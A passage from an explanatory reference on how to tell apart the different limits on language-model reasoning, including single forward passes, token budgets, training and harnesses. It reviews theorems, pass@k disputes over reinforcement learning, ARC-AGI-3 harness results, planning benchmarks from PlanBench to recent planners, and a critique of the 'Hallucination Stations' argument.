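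Rules of this kind can be written in C-RASP, a small programming language for counting earlier symbols and comparing the totals. Researchers have proved that no C-RASP program can compute parity without written steps. Jiang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner can learn anything a C-RASP program can do with written steps. The learner sees all examples up to some length and looks for a simple transformer that fits them. Once the examples are long enough, the transformer it finds is correct on inputs of every length.

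The theorem leaves open how long the examples must be, and real training adjusts the weights gradually instead of searching for a simple transformer. The lack of a C-RASP program also doesn't prove that transformers can't learn parity without written steps. But the prediction fits the evidence from trained models, since small transformers trained by Amiri, Huang and colleagues learned parity by writing out the running result.

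Written steps don't always help, however. Jiang and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks such as recognising prime numbers, using inputs of up to 100 symbols. When the numbers were in binary, models without information about the distances between tokens were right 64% to 95% of the time at the trained lengths, depending on the task, but at most 0.4% of the time on inputs of 101 to 200 symbols. Models that received a specially designed form of this information were right every time, even with 300 symbols. A tester who saw only the first group's results might have concluded that transformers can't learn these tasks.

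*Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (2021) tries to bring expressivity closer to learnability in another way. It requires the constructed transformer to have a margin, so that small disturbances inside the network don't change the answer. With a larger margin, a learner that can search all possible weights can identify a good network from fewer examples, but this isn't guaranteed for ordinary training.

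Qiao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that does arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length. A model that made its first mistake after a billion symbols would still count as a failure. The theorem assumes that the number of permitted ways to write out the reasoning grows slowly, and that the trained weights follow a continuous distribution. Qiao and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable, but real weights have a fixed number of bits and can take only finitely many values, so their distribution isn't continuous. Qiao and colleagues' separate result about fixed precision is closer to real models.

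These theorems don't contradict the one by Jiang and colleagues, because the assumptions differ. Jiang and colleagues multiply the attention scores by log n, which lets the model keep focusing on a few tokens in a very long text. They also allow units that switch abruptly from 0 to 1. In the transformers that Qiao and colleagues study, a single token's influence fades as the text gets longer.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

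Reinforcement learning turns a base model, trained mainly to predict text, into a reasoning model. This training might teach the model to solve new problems, or it might only increase the frequency of solutions that the base model already produces occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began a long dispute about this with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Training on a stronger model's written solutions,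 by contrast, did extend that range.

The order can reverse. For example, suppose the base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average over A and B | Trained model, average over A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Large numbers of attempts also reward guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes and found valid solutions. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing the tests. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, however,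 Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if another model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

Researchers at Nvidia questioned whether the earlier training runs had been long enough. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak.

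Even this doesn't show that the starting model had no chance of success. A model that succeeds in 0.3% of attempts would still fail 1,024 times in a row about one time in twenty. And unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, a language model gives every token some probability, so in theory it could already produce any solution before reinforcement learning.

It is more useful to compare how likely the model was to find the solution before and after training. If the base model finds it once in 100 attempts, it makes sense to say that training made an existing ability more reliable. If the chance was one in 10³⁰, nobody could ever have used that ability, and it is more natural to call it new. The results of Yue and colleagues are good evidence that many training runs made existing abilities more reliable, and ProRL suggests that longer and more varied training can do more. Both studies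 relied mainly on fairly small open models, so they don't settle the matter for the largest reasoning models.

### Unlimited attempts and unlimited excuses

A program that picks tokens at random would print any answer given enough attempts. For a 100-token solution and a vocabulary of 100,000, it would need about 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts. If having an ability only means succeeding under some resource budget, however large, then this program has every ability that can be shown in writing, and so does every trained model.

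A sensible definition therefore limits the number of attempts and specifies who or what picks the right one. In a pass@k test, the tester uses an answer key, which supplies information that the model may not have. A proof checker or a puzzle simulator can identify a correct answer without being given the solution, but then it's part of the system that solved the problem. A vote among the attempts needs no outside checker, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. When answers to a research question can't be checked quickly, one correct answer among 1,000 attempts may be of little use.

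The opposite problem arises when defenders of a model blame every failure on its token allowance. If the model fails with 10,000 tokens, they can ask for 20,000, then 40,000, so no test can refute them. Sceptics can likewise protect their view by attributing every success to memorisation or help from tools.

The claim is testable if it predicts what happens when the token budget changes. For example, a model might fail to track 1,000 cup swaps with a budget of 8,000 tokens when its written solution takes 10,000. If the budget caused the failure, the model should succeed with a little more than 10,000 tokens. If it still fails with 20,000 and stops well before the limit, the budget wasn't the cause, or at least not the only one.

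Some such predictions have held and others have failed. A higher word limit removed nearly all of GPT-5.2's failures in the test by Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, but shorter requests didn't fix Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures in the staged Hanoi test. A defender could suggest another change, but should say in advance what result would count against the new explanation.

### Competence and performance

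Linguists have argued about a similar distinction for decades. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Limited memory, distraction and slips affect performance. Few people understand "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit ran away" when they first hear it. With time and paper, most can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse ran away. On Chomsky's view, they knew the grammar all along but didn't have enough memory to apply it as they listened.

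The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine may fail a test because of constraints that have little to do with what it has learned, and that fair comparisons should put people and machines under similar constraints. Lampinen (2022) gives an example in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* Earlier researchers had reported that people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received training for the task. When given a short prompt with examples, large models did better than the people had.

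Critics object that appealing to competence can become a way to dismiss inconvenient results. If people fail on sentences with four levels of nesting, a linguist can always say that their grammar allows any number of levels but their memory is limited. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater offered an alternative in *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999). They trained small neural networks on nested sentences, and the networks, like people, had more difficulty as the nesting deepened. This limit was part of what the networks had learned, rather than a separate memory limit imposed on an unlimited grammar.

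The same two interpretations apply to models that can write a program for the Tower of Hanoi but can't list the moves correctly. They may know the procedure but fail to carry it out, in which case help with carrying out the steps should remove the failure. Or writing the program and listing the moves may be separate skills, neither of which shows what the model really knows. MAKER's success doesn't settle the question, because its designers supplied the strategy. Gemini's failure with short requests is some evidence against the first interpretation, at least for that model.

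The distinction is therefore most useful as a hypothesis about what would improve performance. Chomsky's example fits this use, because paper and time do help people understand the sentence. Anyone who claims that a language model is competent should likewise name the constraint that limits its performance and predict better results without it.

### What belongs to the system

Removing a constraint often means adding something to the model, such as a place to store notes or a program that runs code. It is then unclear whether the model has the ability or only the larger system does. People also rely on such help, and *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015) argues that humans are Turing-complete for practical purposes because what matters is how they can reason with external supports.

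One could try to draw the line between parts that store information and parts that compute. A Python interpreter clearly does some of the computing. Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python is Turing-complete whatever model it contains, so its Turing-completeness is not evidence about the model. A notebook seems less like outside help, because the model still has to decide what to write and how to use it.

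Qiao and colleagues built a system of the second kind for arithmetic. In each round, the model chooses the next operation in an expression, and simple software copies out the two numbers involved. The model then calculates the result, which the software writes back into the expression. The software never calculates anything or checks the model's work. On expressions with 30 operations, the three models they tested were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate with this system than when asked for the whole answer in a single response.

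The additional steps also made some failures more common. For GLM-4.5-Air, mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126 out of 1,300 expressions, but failures such as incomplete or badly formatted replies rose from 11 to 90. Overall accuracy still increased from 73% to 83%. Thirty operations are far too few for Turing-completeness to matter, so the gain probably comes from giving the model one small step at a time.

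But storage can also change what a system can do in principle. Malach and colleagues proved that state-space models can overcome their memory limit if they can repeatedly read from and write to an external memory, though using a tool once before answering isn't enough. They trained a Mamba model with such a memory on additions with up to five digits, and it could then add 1,000-digit numbers. The claim that state-space models can't add arbitrarily long numbers therefore holds only for models without such a memory.

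Even the way software preserves a model's reasoning can have a large effect, as tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 with two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for all developers and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

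| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model was the same in both columns. Preserving its earlier work made far more difference than raising the effort setting, and the best run with the Provider Adapter was also cheaper than the best with the Standard harness. So 62.7% is the best result under one set of rules about what the model may retain, not a ceiling on what Astra's weights allow.

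In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, OpenAI gave this explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest parts of a game's record when it became too long. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and compressed long conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about one-sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but blaming the allowance led to a prediction that ARC Prize's later results for Astra supported.

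The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing a model with people, who also remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, and ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. In a third setup, Astra could also run code, and it built its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

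These differences are easy to miss when a score is reported without its conditions. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

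## Did confusing the limits cause the predictions to fail?

If forecasters mistook one limit for another, testers should be able to find out which limit caused a given failure. They can keep the model, problems and scoring the same and change one condition at a time.

### Finding the limit behind a failure

It helps to read the failed responses first, because one that breaks off at the output cap calls for a different follow-up test than one that ends early or contains an illegal move:

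| Change | If the model now succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Allow written reasoning | It couldn't do the task in its head | It needs more tokens, makes mistakes, or never learned to use the writing |
| Raise the output cap | The token budget was too small | The cap wasn't the only obstacle |
| Split the task into turns | The length of the response or early stopping was the problem | It probably gets individual steps wrong |
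| Change the answer format | The format or the scoring hid a correct solution | The solution itself is probably wrong |
| Add tools | It could set the problem up but not carry it out | It may not know a correct procedure |
| Retrain the same design | The old weights were the obstacle | Undecided, since other training might work |

Successes are more informative than failures here, because after a failure some other change might still have helped. Letting a model reason in writing helps little if its output is capped at 300 tokens, so a tester may have to combine two changes after trying each alone. If a model succeeds with written reasoning, the tester can also forbid that reasoning to see how much the model can do without it.

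With 100 problems and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a gain of five points could easily be due to chance.

### Planning, from PlanBench to Gemini

In computer science, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Programs called planners have done this for decades. In 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University began testing whether language models could do it too. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) provided a collection of planning problems that many later studies used.

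Its best-known part, Blocksworld, has 600 problems in which one hand rearranges three to five blocks. The shortest solutions take 2 to 16 actions, but any plan that reaches the goal counts. In a 2023 revision, the prompt gave the rules and one solved example, and the model had to write a plan. GPT-4 solved 34% of the problems and InstructGPT-3, an older model, solved 7%. The revision concluded only that "as of right now, LLMs are pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change".

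The group also disguised the problems by renaming the actions. Suppose block B stands on block C, and the goal is to have C on B. In ordinary Blocksworld, the plan is to unstack B from C, put down B, pick up C and stack C on B. In "Mystery Blocksworld", the same plan is to feast B from C, succumb B, attack C and overcome C from B. The names don't affect a planner, but GPT-4 solved only 4% of these problems. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) took such drops as a sign of "approximate retrieval", meaning that the models rebuild plans from patterns in their training text instead of working them out.

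The group's claims also became broader. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that language models can't plan even in a simple domain when they work without outside help. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) said that these models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". It gave a general argument that a system which spends constant time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning. Its example was the question of whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, which no procedure can settle in every case but which a model answers as quickly as any other question.

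This argument confuses a limit on one forward pass with a limit on all machines, and neither explains the Blocksworld results. Unstacking all the blocks and then building the required stacks solves every Blocksworld problem, and takes at most 20 actions for five blocks. A model also runs many forward passes when it writes a plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues considered chain of thought but set it aside in a footnote because it changes the original prompt or training. They also reported that chain-of-thought prompts had hardly improved planning. By the procedure above, this suggests that letting the models write out intermediate steps was not enough. The models had probably never learned to use those steps well, which is a limit of training. But Kambhampati had also ruled out training as a remedy, because he thought fine-tuning a model on planning problems would only turn planning into retrieval.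 Better scores would then not prove that the model could plan, so on this reading no test score could refute the claim.

#### The test of o1

OpenAI released early versions of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, had tested o1-preview:

| Problems | Best earlier language model | o1-preview |
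|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld disguised with random strings | 0% | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks, at least 20 actions | Not reported | 23.6% |

They acknowledged the change by calling o1 an "approximate reasoner", unlike the "approximate retrievers" before it, but considered the gains neither general nor robust. When they gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 of them and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. Running it on a hundred problems cost $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, while a free planner solved every solvable problem in about a quarter of a second.

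They also looked for other limits. Because o1-preview didn't always keep to the required format, they had another model convert its plans before scoring them. Although they couldn't change the token budget, they noticed that o1-preview's hidden reasoning stopped getting longer on harder problems, suspected a cap, and warned that this might be lowering its scores. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group's fuller evaluation, recommended using reasoning models as better but fallible sources of plans for an external program to check.

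#### The latest scores

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems from eight domains of an international planning competition. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks. They generated new problems, allowed no tools, and checked every plan with a program. They also made a disguised version with random strings:

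| System | Solved with normal names, out of 360 | Solved with random strings, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The planners had 30 minutes and one processor core per problem, whereas the models ran on large clusters, so the two used unequal amounts of inference compute. The models' performance was also uneven. In the planetary rover domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems and the planner solved 31. But GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps, which the models of 2022 could not have written.

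Kambhampati had used disguised problems to tell planning from retrieval, and by that test Gemini 3.1 Pro does much more than retrieve plans by their wording. However, it often recognised the domain behind the random strings, and in its reasoning it identified Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure alone. In the four domains it never identified, it still solved 134 problems, compared with 141 under their normal names.

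Newer models also do well on PlanBench itself. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without a planning system around it, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld.

Kambhampati still holds to his explanation. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he agrees that reasoning models can work but suggests they do something closer to retrieval. On this view, the written reasoning makes a good answer easier to retrieve, much as mumbling to oneself can jog one's memory. The models follow steps reliably only up to an "inference horizon" set by their training, which is further out in newer models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, which sells such models, replies in the same article that the failures in Apple's study came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards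 no longer have. He gives no test results there.

The dispute has thus moved from whether models can produce correct plans to how they do it. An inference horizon is still a limit, but it applies to trained models and changes with training. Claiming that such a horizon exists is much weaker than the 2024 claim that language models cannot plan.

### An argument from the computation per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, tried to derive a ceiling from the amount of computation a model does. Their argument has three premises:

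1. For an input of N tokens, a model with internal width d does about N²·d operations, whatever the input is about.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that.
3. Nothing can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires.

They conclude that a model must either get such tasks wrong or get them right only by accident, and they call both outcomes hallucination. To illustrate the first premise, they measured a small Llama model. It did exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem. For the third premise, they cite the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which proves that more computing time makes it possible to solve more problems.

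They extend the conclusion to agents and to checking. They argue that if one agent solves a hard problem, a second agent can't reliably verify the solution, because verifying it is often at least as hard as solving the problem. Their example is the travelling salesperson problem with 20 cities, where confirming that a route is the shortest would mean comparing about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips.

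#### Where the argument goes wrong

The operation count in the first premise is for one forward pass, but the conclusion is about a whole response. In a forum thread about the paper, the user hwayne compares this argument to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

One of Sikka and Sikka's examples shows the difference. They ask a model to list every string of length k made from two symbols. There are 2ᵏ of them, so the work grows exponentially, but so does the number of passes, because the model has to write out the list, and each pass only has to find the next symbol. With one token for each symbol and each separator, the list for k = 13 takes about 115,000 tokens, which fits under GPT-6 Astra's output cap of 128,000. The list for k = 14 takes about 246,000 and doesn't fit. The limit in this example is therefore the token budget.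 Sikka and Sikka also say that a model can't tell how many such strings there are, but counting them only requires calculating 2ᵏ.

Matrix multiplication doesn't support the argument either, even for a single pass. The standard method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, so its length N is at least 2n² tokens, and N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 100, the task takes a million multiplications, while N² alone is at least 400 million. Faster methods also exist, so n³ isn't the minimum.

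The number of operations is also the wrong measure for a single pass, because the limit there is on serial depth. The cup problem would count as easy at every length under the N²·d threshold.

hwayne objects that a solution is often much easier to verify than to find. This is true of Sikka and Sikka's matrix example. One can check whether C is the product of A and B by picking a random list of zeros and ones, r, and comparing C·r with A·(B·r). This takes on the order of n² steps and catches a wrong product at least half the time, so 20 repetitions miss it less than once in a million. But the objection doesn't refute the travelling salesperson example, because nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a route is the shortest.

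#### Their answer on reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka expected the objection that reasoning models write many more tokens, and gave two intuitive reasons why this wouldn't help. One is that each token still comes from the same limited operation, and a single step of the task may need more computation than that operation can do. This matters only if the task has a step that the model can't break into smaller ones. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine breaks any computation into steps that a single pass can handle.

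The other reason is that the reasoning budget is far too small for many complex tasks. This is a different kind of argument, about token budgets, and it is sound. In the 20-city problem, a model that could check one route per token would get through about one in every 475 billion routes before reaching a cap of 128,000 tokens. An exact method takes only about 400 million steps, which is still too many to write out, but an ordinary computer can run it in seconds.

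The paper's claim about agents is therefore weaker than its claim about models, since an agent may be able to run such a program. Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together can do more than one model alone. A single model gains a similar advantage when it runs many times and reads its own notes.

A corrected version also can't use a task's complexity alone to predict how many tokens a model will need. *LLM Complexity* (2026) compared classical algorithmic problems and found that token use doesn't rise steadily with their worst-case running time. A model may use a shortcut on a problem that is hard in general, or a wasteful method on an easy one.

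### The claims side by side

The table covers the main ceiling claims discussed so far, including some that held:

| Claim | Allowance | Strength of "cannot" | What happened | Limit involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A transformer of fixed depth fails to track five cups at some length (Merrill and Sabharwal) | No written steps | For any weights, if TC0 and NC1 differ | Still stands | One forward pass |
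| Parity takes a linear number of written steps (Amiri and colleagues) | Written steps, hard attention | For any weights | Still stands for that design | Number of written steps |
| No state-space model can add numbers of every length (Malach and colleagues) | Unlimited writing, no external memory | For any weights | Still stands; external memory removes the limit | Design |
| Models can't combine two separately learned facts (Balesni and colleagues) | No written reasoning | As trained | The same models combined other pairs of facts | Training |
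| The no-CoT horizon will be about 7 minutes in 2028 (Ward and colleagues) | No written reasoning | A forecast | GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 | Progress in single-pass ability |
| Long answers almost certainly go wrong (LeCun) | No repair of errors | For any model that writes token by token | Better accuracy and voting greatly lengthened error-free chains | Step accuracy |
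| Models fail as multi-step problems grow (Dziri and colleagues) | Worked examples, some training | Did not, or as trained | Later models multiplied longer numbers | Training and step accuracy |
| Reasoning models collapse on larger puzzles (Shojaee and colleagues) | 64,000 tokens, no tools | Did not, but described as a possible fundamental barrier | A system with voting at each move solved 20 discs | Mostly step accuracy; also the cap and impossible puzzles |
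| Reinforcement learning adds no new solutions (Yue and colleagues) | Many attempts | Did not | Longer training solved problems the starting model had always failed | Training |
| Language models can't plan (Kambhampati and colleagues) | Short answers, chain-of-thought prompts, fine-tuning | Worded as a general limit | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than a leading planner | Training |
| o1's planning isn't robust (Valmeekam and colleagues) | Long reasoning, apparently capped | Did not | Later reasoning models solved far larger problems | Training, perhaps the budget |
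| Models and agents can't do tasks that need more than N²·d operations (Sikka and Sikka) | One pass, applied to whole responses | For any weights | The conclusion doesn't follow | One forward pass taken for the whole response |

The theorems with explicit conditions have held up. Most of the claims that have held up less well extended test results to future models or applied a limit outside the conditions under which it was established.

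### Other explanations for the failures

Better training is the strongest alternative to confusion about the limits as an explanation for why the predictions failed. On planning tasks, chain-of-thought prompts let older models write out intermediate steps, but this hardly improved their scores. Scores rose steeply only after developers trained models to reason. Corrêa and colleagues likewise attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 to this training.

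The two explanations overlap, because the training both lengthens the written reasoning and teaches the model to use it. One could separate them by testing GPT-5 on the same planning problems with its reasoning switched off. Corrêa and colleagues ran every model at its default settings, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain would remain without it.

There is also evidence against the simple explanation that models overcame a depth limit by writing down intermediate results. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025 Kambhampati's lab replaced correct reasoning texts with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps in leading open models had little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. In such cases, the text can't contribute as much to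 the answer as it appears to. But many other steps do matter, and meaningless text adds no serial depth.

Added tools explain some impressive scores. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four PlanBench datasets with a planning system around it, but did much worse alone. But the planning system made almost no difference for Gemini-3-flash, and Corrêa and colleagues allowed no tools, so tools can't explain the overall progress in planning.

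Leaked test questions are a concern for PlanBench, whose problems have been public since 2022. When Valmeekam and colleagues disguised the problems in a new way, o1-preview's accuracy fell from 53% to 37%. The drop may be partly because o1-preview had seen the older disguise, although the prompt's wording also changed. Leaks can't explain how models solved the new problems from Corrêa and colleagues, but familiarity with the domains may have helped.

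Some readers turned cautious findings into sweeping ones. The software developer Simon Willison thought the Apple paper got far too much attention. He summarised the result as models running out of output tokens, although the paper reports that accuracy collapsed well before they ran out. Researchers weren't always more careful. One group studying planning went from writing "as of right now" to "cannot" within two years.

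Selective memory is the hardest explanation to test. This reference covers famous and disputed claims, and a failed forecast from a well-known scientist is more likely to become famous than a correct one from a graduate student. The table therefore can't show what share of ceiling claims fail. Measuring that would require collecting every such claim from, say, one year's conference papers before looking at the outcomes.

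### What the corrected claims would have forecast

If confusion between limits caused the failures, then a version of each claim without the confusion should have forecast what happened, or at least have warned of it. The three theorems at the top of the table need no correction. For the others, the results are mixed:

| Topic | Corrected claim | Would it have forecast the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
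| Combining facts | These models fail when they learn the two facts in separate documents | Partly; it allows for success with other facts but gives no rate |
| No-CoT horizon | No correction needed, since the forecast named its conditions | No; it was simply too low |
| Error accumulation | Without repair, the horizon depends on step accuracy | Yes, given the error rates |
| Multi-step problems | These models fail on larger problems after this training | No; it doesn't cover later models |
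| Apple's puzzles | These models make mistakes in long lists of moves, and 13 discs don't fit under the cap | Partly; it suggests that checking each move would help |
| Reinforcement learning | These training runs mostly made existing solutions more frequent | No; it doesn't cover longer training |
| Planning before o1 | These models plan badly, even with chain-of-thought prompts | No; it gives no reason to expect o1 |
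| Planning with o1 | This model fails on most longer problems, perhaps because of a cap | Partly; it warns that scores could rise, but not by how much |
| Computation per token | A model can't finish a task that takes more written steps than its budget allows | Yes; it predicts that longer responses and tools extend the range |

Confusing the limits therefore explains only some of the failed predictions. It is the central error in "Hallucination Stations" and in the argument that constant time per token rules out planning. For most of the test results, the corrected claim would have been true but would not have predicted how the next model would perform. A forecaster who distinguished all the limits would still have needed a good estimate of how fast training would improve, as the no-CoT forecast by Ward and colleagues shows.

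Confusing the limits could still have made forecasters overconfident. GPT-4's failure at planning in 2023 was a fact about one model, but a forecaster who wrongly believed that it followed from the way all language models produce tokens would have had a reason to expect later models to fail too.

### Concluding that there is no ceiling

The opposite mistake is to infer that language models have no reasoning limit because transformers are Turing-complete. While criticising "Hallucination Stations", hwayne writes that a language model can solve any decidable problem with enough predictions. This is right for some set of weights with enough memory, but it doesn't follow for a particular trained model.

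*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) tested models on problems from increasingly complex classes of formal language. Accuracy fell clearly from the simplest class, the regular languages, to the most complex, where even a Turing machine may never finish. Writing more didn't reliably help. One Qwen model produced some of the longest reasoning in the study but was only moderately accurate, so it would have been wrong to expect that model to succeed just because it had enough tokens.

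Successes with written reasoning can also mislead people about what a model can do in a single pass. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Bubeck, the model relied on its own chain of thought and not on a proof checker. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, also a reasoning model, had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI.

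These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't do advanced mathematics, but they don't refute any claim about a single forward pass. To test such a claim on a FrontierMath problem with a short answer, the model would have to answer immediately. The unit distance result can't be used for this test, because writing the proof alone takes many forward passes.
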